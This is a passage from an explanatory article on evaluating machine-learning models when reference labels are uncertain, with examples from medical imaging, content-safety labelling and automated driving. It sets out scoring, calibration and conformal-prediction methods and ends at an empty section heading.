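Because adjudication is expensive, researchers often reserve it for disputed cases, which can hide errors. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, which concerns a national screening programme, specialists did not review some images. If the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on the severity of such an image, their shared grade became the reference answer. If both missed the disease, both would be marked correct.

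The effect on a measured error rate can be large. Suppose an algorithm and a grader each miss 10 of 100 diseased eyes, including six of the same ones. The panel sees only the eight eyes on which they disagree, and grades them all correctly. The six shared misses enter the reference as healthy, so the reference has 94 diseased eyes, of which the algorithm missed four. Its measured miss rate is 4.3%, although the true rate is 10%.

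### Later outcomes

A reference answer taken from a biopsy or from patient follow-up does not depend on anyone's judgment of the original image, so it can expose mistakes that an entire profession shares. It is usually the strongest evidence available when the task is to predict a fact. However, the input may not contain enough information to determine that answer, as with the undecidable ultrasound scan described earlier.

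Outcome data also has gaps. Doctors often recommend a biopsy when a region of a scan looks suspicious, so a test set of only biopsied patients will contain few of the cancers that nobody suspected. Follow-up can fill this gap if it lasts long enough. A breast radiologist quoted in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) said it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was wrong. When patients never come back, it is hard to tell why. The treatment may have worked, the patient may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or the patient may have become worse and gone to another doctor.

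### Five tools in one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 observing how a major US hospital evaluated five diagnostic tools. They attended 31 meetings and interviewed the managers involved, most of whom also worked as radiologists. The managers first studied the developers' published scores and then tried each tool on the hospital's own cases. All five tools had high published scores, but none met the managers' expectations in these pilots.

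| Tool | Reported score | Developers' reference answer | Hospital's reference answer | Taken further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Yes |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Yes |
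| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Yes |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist, with some biopsies and three-month follow-up | Unclear |

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the disappointment to the labels. Experts' recorded answers, which they call "know-what", leave out the "know-how" that experts use to deal with uncertainty in practice. For instance, the radiologists who labelled images for the mammogram tool deliberately did not look at each patient's earlier scans, so that they and the model would see the same input. This made the comparison fair to the model, but it tested the radiologists on a task they never perform at work, where skipping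 the earlier scans would be malpractice.

That explanation fits some of the tools better than others. The developers of both breast tools had used biopsies or long follow-up, which are stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. The hospital's own reference answers were weaker in both cases. A disagreement between the mammogram tool and the hospital's radiologist did not show which was wrong, and one manager reported many cases in which the tool was wrong and many in which the radiologist was. The ultrasound pilot used a three-month follow-up, although the hospital's own radiologist considered a year necessary.

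Bone age is a harder case because no outside test exists. Radiologists compare an X-ray of a child's hand with pictures in an atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases and methods. The tool could therefore match its developers' radiologists closely and still disagree with the hospital's. The managers considered this possibility, and one admitted she did not know how consistent the hospital's own experts were.

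The managers could sometimes recognise a bad output without a precise reference answer. When they displayed the brain tool's outline of one tumour, a manager complained that it "takes half the scalp with it". Radiologists disagree about the exact edge of a tumour, but no acceptable outline includes the scalp. The managers then inspected the hospital's own outlines and found patchy areas there too.

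A hospital wanted a chest X-ray tool to move urgent X-rays to the front of a queue, so it changed the reference answer for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". An output that marked an enlarged heart as abnormal was then correct by the developers' labels and wrong by the hospital's.

The study describes the pilots mainly through the managers' reactions, so it is hard to tell how much the tools, the hospital's reference answers, and differences in patients and equipment each contributed to the gap. Five image classifiers in one hospital in 2019 are also too few to show how common such gaps are. The managers took three of the tools further despite the poor results. They thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that a flawed tool would improve on it, and they could tolerate false alarms from a tool that only reordered a queue.

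### Written policies

For many tasks, a company or a public body defines in writing what should count as a violation and asks annotators to apply that definition. Röttger and colleagues (2022) call this the prescriptive approach to labelling and contrast it with a descriptive approach, in which annotators give their own opinions. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) write in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that the prescriptive approach is meant to reduce variation between annotators, while the descriptive approach is often meant to capture it.

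Disagreement among annotators means different things under the two approaches. If annotators split 60 to 40 over whether a post breaks a written rule, either the rule is unclear or some of them have misapplied it, and the rule's author can rewrite it or train the annotators. The same split over whether the post offends them may be the correct result, so a developer who collects opinions and then treats the minority's answers as mistakes has confused the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues accept that no instructions remove subjectivity completely, and many safety tasks combine both approaches.

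When a policy sets the reference answer, the correct answer is whatever the policy requires. Comparing labels and outputs with the policy can reveal inconsistent labelling and broken rules, but not a mistake in the policy itself, such as a missing category.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, looked for what such a policy might miss. They asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images made from prompts designed to provoke harmful results. The form listed fixed categories of harm, such as bias, sexual content and violence, and allowed free comments. In 5,372 comments, people described fear at distorted faces, distress at red paint that looked like blood, and anger at images that did not match the prompt. A model could avoid every harm listed on the form and still produce images that upset people for these reasons.

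The comments do not show how common such reactions are, because a third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each. Disliking an image is different from being harmed by it, so a developer might reasonably leave some of these complaints out of a safety policy. That would be a decision about what the system must do, and the developer could not have seen the need for it from the labels alone.

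### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Developers sometimes ask annotators for facts, then decide for themselves whether those facts break a rule. For example, a block of flats might ban aggressive dogs. One annotator looks at a photograph and says whether the dog looks aggressive, while another reads the ban and says whether the same dog breaks it. The two questions seem interchangeable because the ban depends only on whether the dog is aggressive.

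Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that annotators label the same object differently depending on whether they are asked a factual question or a normative one, which asks them to judge whether someone has broken a rule. Training a model on factual labels and then using it to make normative judgments introduced what they call "a notable measurement error".

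Even a model that reproduces its labels perfectly would repeat this error in use. If annotators call 30 of 100 dogs aggressive but would say that only 20 break the ban, a model that matches the factual labels would wrongly flag at least ten owners whom human judges would have cleared. It would still get a perfect score on a test that also used factual labels. People may hesitate more when their answer amounts to an accusation, or they may consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Whatever the reason, these false accusations result from the developers' choice of question.

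The remedy is to ask annotators the question the system will have to answer. A landlord who wants to know which tenants people would judge to be breaking the rule needs normative labels, while a vet who wants to know which dogs look aggressive needs factual ones. The normative judgments may still be unfair, since people might excuse a violation for bad reasons.

### Specialists and the public

Companies often treat the labels of their trust-and-safety specialists as correct. These specialists typically write the guidelines for judging whether content is safe and oversee the evaluations. Wang and colleagues compared specialists' labels with those of a large, deliberately varied group of ordinary annotators.

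The comparison used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Specialists gave each conversation one label. The other group was 104 people in the United States who each judged all 350 conversations, after 19 unreliable annotators were removed. Their majority view differed from the specialists' label on 34% of the conversations. The specialists chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

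Some of these differences came from knowledge of the rules. In one conversation, a user celebrated the Fourth of July with fireworks and the chatbot wished them fun. The specialists judged this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Few ordinary readers would think of that, especially as American firework laws vary from state to state. The two groups cited breaches of company policy about equally often, but largely in different conversations, so the correlation between their judgments on these breaches was 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political affiliation and 0.66 for harmful content.

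Other differences are harder to explain by missing information. In one conversation, the user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny" and the chatbot replied by asking why the user wanted to know. Of the 104 annotators, 70 considered the conversation safe, but the specialists marked it as biased. Across the dataset, the specialists cited bias about inherited characteristics in 24.6% of conversations, and the annotators in 11.6%.

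The annotators made many mistakes if the company's policy defines safety, but if the aim is to predict what the public would find harmful, the specialists flagged many conversations that most people accepted. Wang and colleagues prefer to describe the two groups as having different expertise. That is reasonable for the fireworks, where one group knew a rule that the other did not, but it gives a developer no way to decide whether a single system should allow or block a remark. The dataset also has no information about the specialists' backgrounds, so it cannot show how much their labels reflect policy rather than their own views.

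### The people affected

A majority of all annotators can outvote the people a remark is about. In one of the 350 conversations, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied with enthusiasm. Among White annotators, 44% judged this unsafe, compared with 59% of Asian, 70% of Latine and 71% of Black annotators. By majority vote, every group except the White annotators would have labelled it unsafe.

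Gordon and colleagues (2022) propose jury learning, in which the developer explicitly chooses who should sit on a jury, for example six women and six men, or extra seats for people who are often the targets of online abuse. A model learns from past labels how each annotator in the dataset tends to respond. For a new comment, the system draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts how each would label it and combines the predictions into a verdict. It can repeat the draw many times so that the result does not depend on one set of jurors.

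In the lynching conversation, the label can depend on who is on the jury. If jurors voted in the proportions above, a jury of 12 White annotators would cast about 5.3 votes for "unsafe" on average, short of a majority, while a jury of six White and six Black annotators would cast about 6.9, which is a majority. The developer would have to defend the choice of jury openly.

Under this approach, the correct answer is whatever the chosen jury would decide. This can reveal errors that matter to a group that a majority would outvote. But the jurors are predictions about real people, so a system may misrepresent someone whose earlier labels were few or unusual. Assigning seats by demographic group can also hide differences within each group. In Wang and colleagues' data, agreement with the specialists varied only slightly between demographic groups and the confidence intervals mostly overlapped,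 so the large gap in the lynching conversation is not typical. The method does not settle who should choose the seats.

### A regulator's imagined driver

Nobody can write down the correct steering angle and speed for every moment on a road. Regulators of automated driving therefore ask how well an imagined human driver would have handled the same situation.

United Nations Regulation 157 requires that automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane, cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It has specific rules for some situations, such as another car cutting in, and for others it refers to what "a competent and careful human driver" could do to minimise the risk. Its guidance includes a simple mathematical model of that driver, who takes a set time to notice the danger and more time to start braking, then brakes at a set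 rate. Engineers can simulate this driver in a given situation to see whether a collision was preventable.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase for a broader purpose. It requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard concerns a level of safety, so one collision does not show that a vehicle falls below it. The simulated driver in the UN guidance can be used to judge a single incident.

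Anyone can check whether a collision happened, but whether a careful driver would have avoided it is a hypothetical question, and the answer depends on the reaction time and braking strength that the regulator assumes. If the regulator assumes a slower driver, more collisions count as unpreventable, and the standard excuses more of the system's failures. The standard can identify a vehicle that drives worse than a careful person, but it gives no reason to criticise a vehicle for a crash that no person could have prevented, even if better sensors would have prevented it. It also assumes that the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions. Errors outside those conditions raise separate legal questions.

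### Whether reference answers are made or found

Researchers disagree about whether reference answers are objective. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that people construct every reference answer. Someone chooses what to observe, which features to record, which labels to allow and who assigns them, and different choices would have produced different answers.

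Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The researchers who trained it merged these into five broader types, retrained the model and reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can tell which set of labels is right without knowing the use, such as choosing a landing site for a rover. They also describe a well-known dataset of mushrooms with two labels, edible and poisonous. Its source also contained mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the dataset's creator labeled poisonous without recording which they were.

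Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the stronger claim that correctness in medicine is coherence with a professional standard that nobody has fully written down, "not correspondence with mind-independent reality". The example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. These cells vary continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced specialists classify borderline ones differently. Gitau says that when two specialists disagree, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of the standard. On this view, 94% accuracy on a test does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

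The opposing view is that reference answers approximate facts, some better than others. Högberg and colleagues reply that different choices would have led to a different reference answer. But this shows only that people could have written other labels, not that those labels would have been equally accurate.

The paper's examples are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of its title. One is a catalogue of Martian craters that counted a crater as fresh only if the dataset contained an image from before it formed and another from after. According to the paper, the catalogue probably labels some "genuinely fresh" craters as not fresh, which makes sense only if a crater's age is a fact that the label can get wrong. Similarly, a mushroom of unknown edibility is either poisonous or not, whatever its label. The two maps of Mars need not conflict, since the same terrain can belong to both a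 narrow category and a broader one, just as an animal can be both a terrier and a dog. The score probably rose at least partly because confusing two similar terrains no longer counted as an error once they shared a label.

Gitau's account is more convincing where no further fact could settle the dispute, but a single medical task can also include questions that facts could settle. The criteria Gitau cites require abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow for a diagnosis of myeloma. Doctors chose that threshold and could choose another, but whether a particular patient's disease will get worse is not a matter of convention. A standard that often led to wrong predictions about this would be bad, however consistently doctors applied it.

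Högberg and colleagues recommend building several sets of reference answers for one problem and reporting a model's score on each. Where the sets disagree, it helps to ask whether more evidence could settle the matter. In the retinopathy study, a second photograph taken with a clean lens could have shown whether a dark spot was dust or a microaneurysm. But the doctors had to agree on a rule for whether a retina with many haemorrhages should count as moderate or severe, because no photograph could have settled that.

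## Scoring a model when the reference answer is uncertain

The usual way to score a model is to take the majority label for each test item and count how often the model matches it. An image that six out of ten experts call positive then counts as much as one that all ten call positive, as *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model's errors fall on items with a clear answer or on items that divided the experts.

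### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, a test has 100 items, each with two possible labels. All the annotators agree on 80 items, and they split 60 to 40 on each of the other 20. Model S gives the minority label on six of the split items and matches the majority on the rest of the test. Model C gives the wrong label on six of the items where all the annotators agree and matches the majority on the rest. Scored against the majority labels, both models get 94%.

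Suppose a new annotator from the same group labels every item. If the model gives label c to item x, the chance that she agrees is P(c|x), so adding up these chances over all items gives the expected number of agreements.

| | Clear items | Split items | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 80 × 1 = 80 | 14 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 10.8 | 90.8% |
| Model C | 74 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 74 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 86% |
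| Best possible model | 80 × 1 = 80 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 92% |

Model S does better because 40% of annotators would have given the answers counted as its errors, whereas none would have given Model C's wrong answers.

Even the best possible model reaches only 92%, because no single answer can agree with more annotators than the most popular label does. For N items, the ceiling is the average of the largest label probability on each item:

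ceiling = (1/N) × Σ max_c P(c|x_i)

The ceiling of 92% is also the average score a new annotator would get against the majority labels, so both models, at 94%, would seem to beat a typical human on the usual test. But two randomly chosen annotators would agree on 90.4% of the items, since they give the same label to a split item with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Model S agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, and Model C agrees with them less often.

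These calculations assume that the split votes reflect real ambiguity. If the 40% were careless, Model S made six ordinary errors and the two models deserved the same score. The ceiling also comes out too high when each item has few votes. If a large group is evenly divided on an item, the item's true ceiling is 50%, but a sample of five votes always has a majority of at least three. The majority share averages 69% in samples of five votes and is still about 56% in samples of 50.

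### Skin conditions with several possible diagnoses

Doctors often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they see. Evaluators have usually reduced several of these lists to one answer. In the test described in Google Research's *Using Deep Learning to Inform Differential Diagnoses of Skin Diseases* (2019), for example, three dermatologists diagnosed each of 3,756 cases, and a voting process produced the reference labels. The system's first choice matched the reference label in 71% of cases, and its top three choices included it in 93%.

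Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a method that keeps the uncertainty in the reference answers. They had 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii and kept 1,939 for testing. Each case had up to three photographs and diagnoses from at least three dermatologists. The list of conditions the dermatologists chose from eventually had 419 entries. They also rated their confidence in each diagnosis. Because these ratings are not comparable between doctors, the researchers used them only to rank each doctor's diagnoses, treating equal ratings as ties.

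The usual way to combine such lists is inverse rank normalisation. A condition gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. Tied conditions share the points for their place. Stutz and colleagues call a condition's share of the total points its plausibility.

Six dermatologists diagnosed one photograph in the study. Two ranked haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, first. A third tied it for first with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and one other condition, and a fourth ranked it second. A fifth listed only melanoma, and three others ranked melanoma below first. The formula gives haemangioma 2.83 of the 8.67 points, or 33%, and melanoma 2.33 points, or 27%. The usual evaluation keeps only the top condition, so the reference answer is haemangioma and "melanoma" counts as an error.

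Stutz and colleagues instead treat the plausibilities as uncertain. They draw 1,000 possible sets of plausibilities for each case, using one of two statistical models.

One model is a probabilistic version of inverse rank normalisation. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 100%. The draws centre on the original shares, and a reliability parameter, γ, sets how closely they cluster. γ acts like a number of annotators, so a higher value expresses more trust in the labels. The standard deviation of haemangioma's share is about 14 percentage points when γ is 10 and about 5 points when γ is 100. When γ is 10, melanoma often gets a larger share than haemangioma.

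This model is convenient, but its points system is arbitrary. The other one, the Plackett–Luce model, describes how a doctor might produce a ranking. The doctor picks a first condition with a probability proportional to its plausibility, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. If λ_a is the plausibility of condition a and all the plausibilities add up to 1, then:

P(a first, b second, c third) = λ_a × λ_b / (1 − λ_a) × λ_c / (1 − λ_a − λ_b)

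With plausibilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of ranking the three conditions in that order is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 × 0.2/0.2 = 0.3. For tied conditions, the researchers add up the probabilities of every order that fits the tie. They then infer which plausibilities could have produced the observed rankings, and they raise the reliability by counting each ranking several times. The model assumes that all the dermatologists rank independently from the same plausibilities, which would fail if some of them had learned the same mistaken rule.

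To score a classifier, Stutz and colleagues take the top condition in each draw as the reference answer and check whether the classifier's top three conditions include it. The adjusted accuracy is the average over all draws and cases:

adjusted top-3 accuracy = average over cases of P(the top condition is among the classifier's three)

For the photograph above, one classifier listed haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another listed haemangioma, melanoma and one kind of mole. Both lists contain haemangioma, so the usual method counts both as correct. Under Plackett–Luce, the list without melanoma scores 0.70 and the list with it scores 1.00. Under the probabilistic version of inverse rank normalisation, the scores are 0.52 and 0.99.

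At least a quarter of the test cases had substantial uncertainty about which condition ranked first. The usual method typically overestimated performance. Stutz and colleagues call the overestimate severe, but they show it in charts and give no single figure. Its size depends on how reliable the annotators are assumed to be, and it disappears if they are trusted completely. At a medium reliability, one classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. That figure measures the spread of possible scores, not the size of the overestimate.

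Accuracy fell much further when a classifier had to give exactly the right set of two or three top conditions, and the ranking of the four classifiers also changed. Average overlap is more lenient because it gives partial credit for sets that share some conditions. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but the annotations still often supported more than one risk level for the same patient. This makes it hard even to define a classifier's accuracy on high-risk cases.

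Two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most uncertain cases and blamed most of the disagreement on inconclusive images or missing information, and only a little on annotators' mistakes. That supports treating the disagreement as real, although two people's opinions of selected cases are weak evidence about the whole dataset.

The method is limited because it measures uncertainty about which label is the most plausible, and this uncertainty disappears as annotators are added, even when the item stays ambiguous. Suppose ten annotators split six to four and γ is 10. "Majority label first" then holds in about 75% of draws, and the adjusted scores are 92.0% for Model S and 88.9% for Model C. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40 and γ is 100, it holds in about 98% of draws, and the scores are 93.8% and 93.6%. The gap between the models nearly disappears, although the proportion of people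 who would disagree with each answer has not changed. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that top-label accuracy can miss ambiguity, which is one reason they also score sets of conditions.

### Removing slips from the disagreement

Expected agreement with a new annotator has a different weakness, which is that it credits a model for matching people's slips. Gordon and colleagues proposed the disagreement deconvolution in 2021 to deal with this. It estimates each annotator's stable opinion, the label she would give most often if asked repeatedly, and compares the model with those opinions.

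A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Suppose a share s of annotators have the stable opinion that a comment is toxic, and everyone accidentally gives the opposite of their opinion with probability ε. The share who say "toxic" is then q = s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε, which rearranges to:

s = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 10% and annotators split 90 to 10, s is 0.8/0.8, or 100%. The whole minority consists of slips, so a model that gives the minority answer scores 0. If annotators split 60 to 40, s is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Most of the minority remains after correcting for slips, and a model that gives the minority answer scores 0.375.

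The result depends on ε, which researchers can estimate by asking the same people twice. Using one value for every item is doubtful, because an estimate from easy items could be too low for harder ones, and some slips would then be treated as opinions. A consistent answer can also reflect a misunderstanding of the instructions rather than an opinion. Stutz and colleagues note that the method handles only tasks with two possible labels where each annotator chooses one, so it could not use the dermatologists' ranked lists.

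### Comparing whole distributions

All the scores so far look at a model's chosen answers. But a classifier usually assigns a probability to every label, and an evaluator can compare those probabilities with the annotators' label distribution. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where Q(c|x) is the model's probability for label c:

D = Σ P(c|x) × log(P(c|x) / Q(c|x))

The sum runs over all labels, and D is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For an item with a 60 to 40 split, a model that puts 99% on the majority label gets a divergence of about 1.18, using natural logarithms. A model that puts only 40% on that label gets 0.08, even though it ranks the labels in the wrong order. The measure penalises false certainty far more than a slight preference for the less popular answer.

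This is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best expected score only by predicting the true distribution. Scoring by agreement with the majority label is not strictly proper, because a model gets the same score whether it assigns that label 99% or the correct 60%.

The divergence is also sensitive to stray votes. Suppose an item is clear, but one of 50 annotators clicks on the wrong label. A model that puts 99.99% on the right label gets a divergence of about 0.09, slightly worse than the model above that put the labels in the wrong order. The Brier score, which adds up squared differences between probabilities, penalizes such cases less severely. With any of these measures, the evaluator assumes that the vote shares are close to the distribution that matters.

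Evaluators can also adapt measures that expect yes-or-no labels so that they accept probabilities instead. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* describes versions of the AUC, the ranking measure from the retinopathy study, that do this and take no longer to compute than the ordinary version. A natural way to use probabilities as labels is to count an image with six positive votes out of ten as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

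### Whether a model's confidence is right

A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the predictions to which it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The definition becomes unclear when annotators disagree about what is right. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, replace the single correct label with one drawn at random from the annotator distribution. Their condition is:

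P(drawn label = model's top label | model's confidence = p) = p, for every p

If annotators split 60 to 40 on a large set of similar items, a calibrated model should be about 60% confident in the majority label.

Developers usually correct a model's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide its raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose T to fit a set of labelled examples, normally using majority labels. When annotators split 60–40 on an item, the majority label is still treated as the correct answer, so this procedure rewards confidence close to 100%.

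Tao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with two clear groups of points and one group whose labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when they scored against majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when they scored against labels drawn from the true distribution.

The same bias appeared on CIFAR-10H, the collection of small photographs with about 51 labels each. For one network, fitting to majority labels gave T = 2.03, and fitting to the annotators' distributions gave T = 3.18. If one label's raw score is six points higher than that of its only rival, the network's confidence in that label is 95% at the first temperature and 87% at the second.

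Across four datasets, the best of the proposed corrections, which uses the full label distributions, reduced the gap by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, have labels from many real annotators. The two skin-image datasets have artificial label distributions based on how dermatologists tend to confuse conditions, so they are weaker evidence about real clinical disagreement.

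Some researchers argue that calibration has no clear meaning when annotators legitimately disagree. Tao and colleagues reply that their measure captures the overconfidence a user would experience if each prediction were checked against one annotator's label. That is reasonable for a content filter, whose users are much like the annotators. It is less satisfactory in medicine, because a patient wants to know the chance of having cancer, not the share of doctors who would diagnose it. If eight out of ten doctors mistake a melanoma for a mole, a model that is 80% confident in "mole" matches the split among doctors but favors the wrong diagnosis. Laboratory examination doesn't always resolve the uncertainty either. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which agreement on tissue samples reached a kappa of only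 about 0.5.

### Giving a set of answers with a guarantee

Another response to uncertainty is to let a model return several labels. Conformal prediction chooses the size of this set so that it contains the correct label with at least a stated probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here C(X) is the set for input X, Y is its correct label, and α is the error rate the developer accepts. The developer takes n labelled examples that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gave to each correct label. The threshold τ is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of these probabilities, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a new input, the set contains every label whose probability is at least τ. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, τ is the tenth smallest value. If that value is 0.15, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

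The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although a bad model will need large prediction sets. It requires the examples and the new input to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. It also applies only to the kind of label used in the examples. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, point out that when developers use majority labels, the guarantee covers only those labels.

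In the 100-item test, sets that contain only the majority label would cover every majority label, but they would contain a new annotator's label 92% of the time overall and 60% on split items. A developer who had promised 95% coverage would appear to have exceeded the target when scored against majority labels. In the dermatology data, Stutz and colleagues checked sets designed for 72% coverage against the experts' annotations and found that they fell short by 10% on average.

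Monte Carlo conformal prediction addresses this by drawing several labels for each example from the experts' combined distribution and using all of them to set the threshold. In ten draws, a photograph with a 60 to 40 split would appear about six times with one label and four times with the other. Repeated draws from one photograph are not separate examples, so the standard guarantee doesn't carry over automatically, and the researchers had to establish new ones. The method closed the gap in the skin data. Raising coverage this way generally means returning more labels, which makes the answers less specific.

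The new guarantee is still about what experts would say. Nobody observed the patients' true conditions, so nobody can guarantee that a set contains them. A developer must also choose how to combine the experts' opinions, and if that choice is poor, the guarantee is still valid but applies to the wrong distribution.

### Comparing models with experts

Uncertain labels can make a weak model look as good as an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing an expert's answer to a biased coin toss. If a share p of experts choose the majority label on an item, another expert from the same group should choose it with probability p. Averaging p over the items gives that expert's expected accuracy, which is the ceiling derived above.

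On a two-label test where p is 0.6 throughout, an expert should score about 60% and someone guessing at random about 50%. The expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 items right. If p is 0.9, that chance is 99%. A low human score may therefore be due more to the test than to the person's ability.

Rare conditions reduce scores further on one widely used measure. The F1 score combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are reported). If a share m of items is positive, the expected F1 is:

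F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

For a condition present in 1% of scans, an expert with p = 0.9 should get an F1 of only 0.15, because false alarms among the many healthy patients outnumber the true cases.

Elangovan and colleagues tested these predictions on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists labeled the X-rays for nine findings, and the researchers compared the answers of three other radiologists and four AI models with the majority label. The three radiologists' accuracy averaged 95% on items where the five agreed and 63% on items where the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

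The comparison between radiologists and AI models also depended on how certain the labels were. For support devices, such as tubes, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 where the labels were certain, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each scored more than 22 points lower. Where the labels were least certain, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the four models averaged 0.76. A single overall score combines these results. Earlier studies had reported expert-level performance on CheXpert because a model's F1 of 0.60 was close to the radiologists' 0.62.

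Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement and giving most weight to the items with high agreement. The separate scores are useful, but giving most weight to high-agreement items can leave out the patients who matter most. In the Polish retinopathy study described earlier, specialists disagreed about nearly everyone with serious disease. A model could do well on the cases they agreed about and still fail most of the sick patients. The coin-toss account also treats experts as interchangeable, so it doesn't allow for a specialist who is right when her colleagues are wrong.

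The choice of cases can also bias scores downward. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a leave-one-out comparison, which sets aside one dermatologist and scores that person alongside the models, so that doctors aren't scored against answers they helped to write. But this method requires complete, separable diagnoses from all three dermatologists, and only 78 of the 318 cases that all three considered gradable met the study's conditions. Those 78 cases had more possible diagnoses and lower average confidence than the 240 excluded ones, so scores on them probably understate how well doctors and models would do on the full set.

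### Stable rankings and the number of raters

People often use a benchmark to decide which of several systems is best. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, ask whether the ranking would survive a change of annotators. They rank the systems using all the annotators, rank them again using random subsets of a fixed size, and average the correlation between the rankings:

stability = average of τ_b(ranking from all annotators, ranking from a subset)

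Kendall's rank correlation, τ_b, is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. If two adjacent systems swap places in a ranking of three with no ties, two pairs keep their order and one does not, so τ_b is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Majority voting can be unstable because removing one person can change the outcome of a three-to-two vote. Bonagiri and colleagues state that a single item with a one-vote margin is enough to push stability below 1. Their proof sketch also requires the systems' scores to be close. If one system leads by 30 points, changing one item's label will not affect the order.

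Bonagiri and colleagues start from the Dawid–Skene approach of estimating each annotator's error rates, but keep the resulting probabilities instead of picking one label. Each item's credit is the average value of its possible quality levels, weighted by their probabilities. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong (worth 0), a 50% chance of being partly right (worth 0.5) and a 30% chance of being right (worth 1), it earns 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. A system's score is its average credit. They report more stable rankings than with majority voting, both in simulations and on human-labelled benchmarks. But two of their four human datasets compare only two systems, so the ranking can only stay the same or reverse.

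The theory behind the method assumes that the number of items grows without limit and that every answer has one true quality level. The second assumption gives the method the same weakness as Dawid–Skene on ambiguous items. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable but wouldn't measure their quality.

The number of raters a benchmark needs depends on what its developers want to measure. Tao and colleagues found that training with a single annotation per item, drawn at random from the annotators, matched the calibration they got from full distributions. The randomness averages out across items. For the same reason, one random annotator per item gives an unbiased estimate of a model's expected agreement. On the 100-item test, this estimate for Model S would average 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

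However, one label per item cannot show which items are ambiguous. Elangovan and colleagues stress that a single answer does not mean experts would agree on it, and they treat an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion. Estimating the ceiling or separating scores by agreement requires several votes per item, and even five can mislead, as the evenly divided item showed. To find out whether a ranking needs more raters, developers can repeat the stability calculation with increasingly large subsets and check whether the order settles. They also need enough items, because someone guessing at random between two labels has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 80% on ten items.

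### Allowing a third verdict

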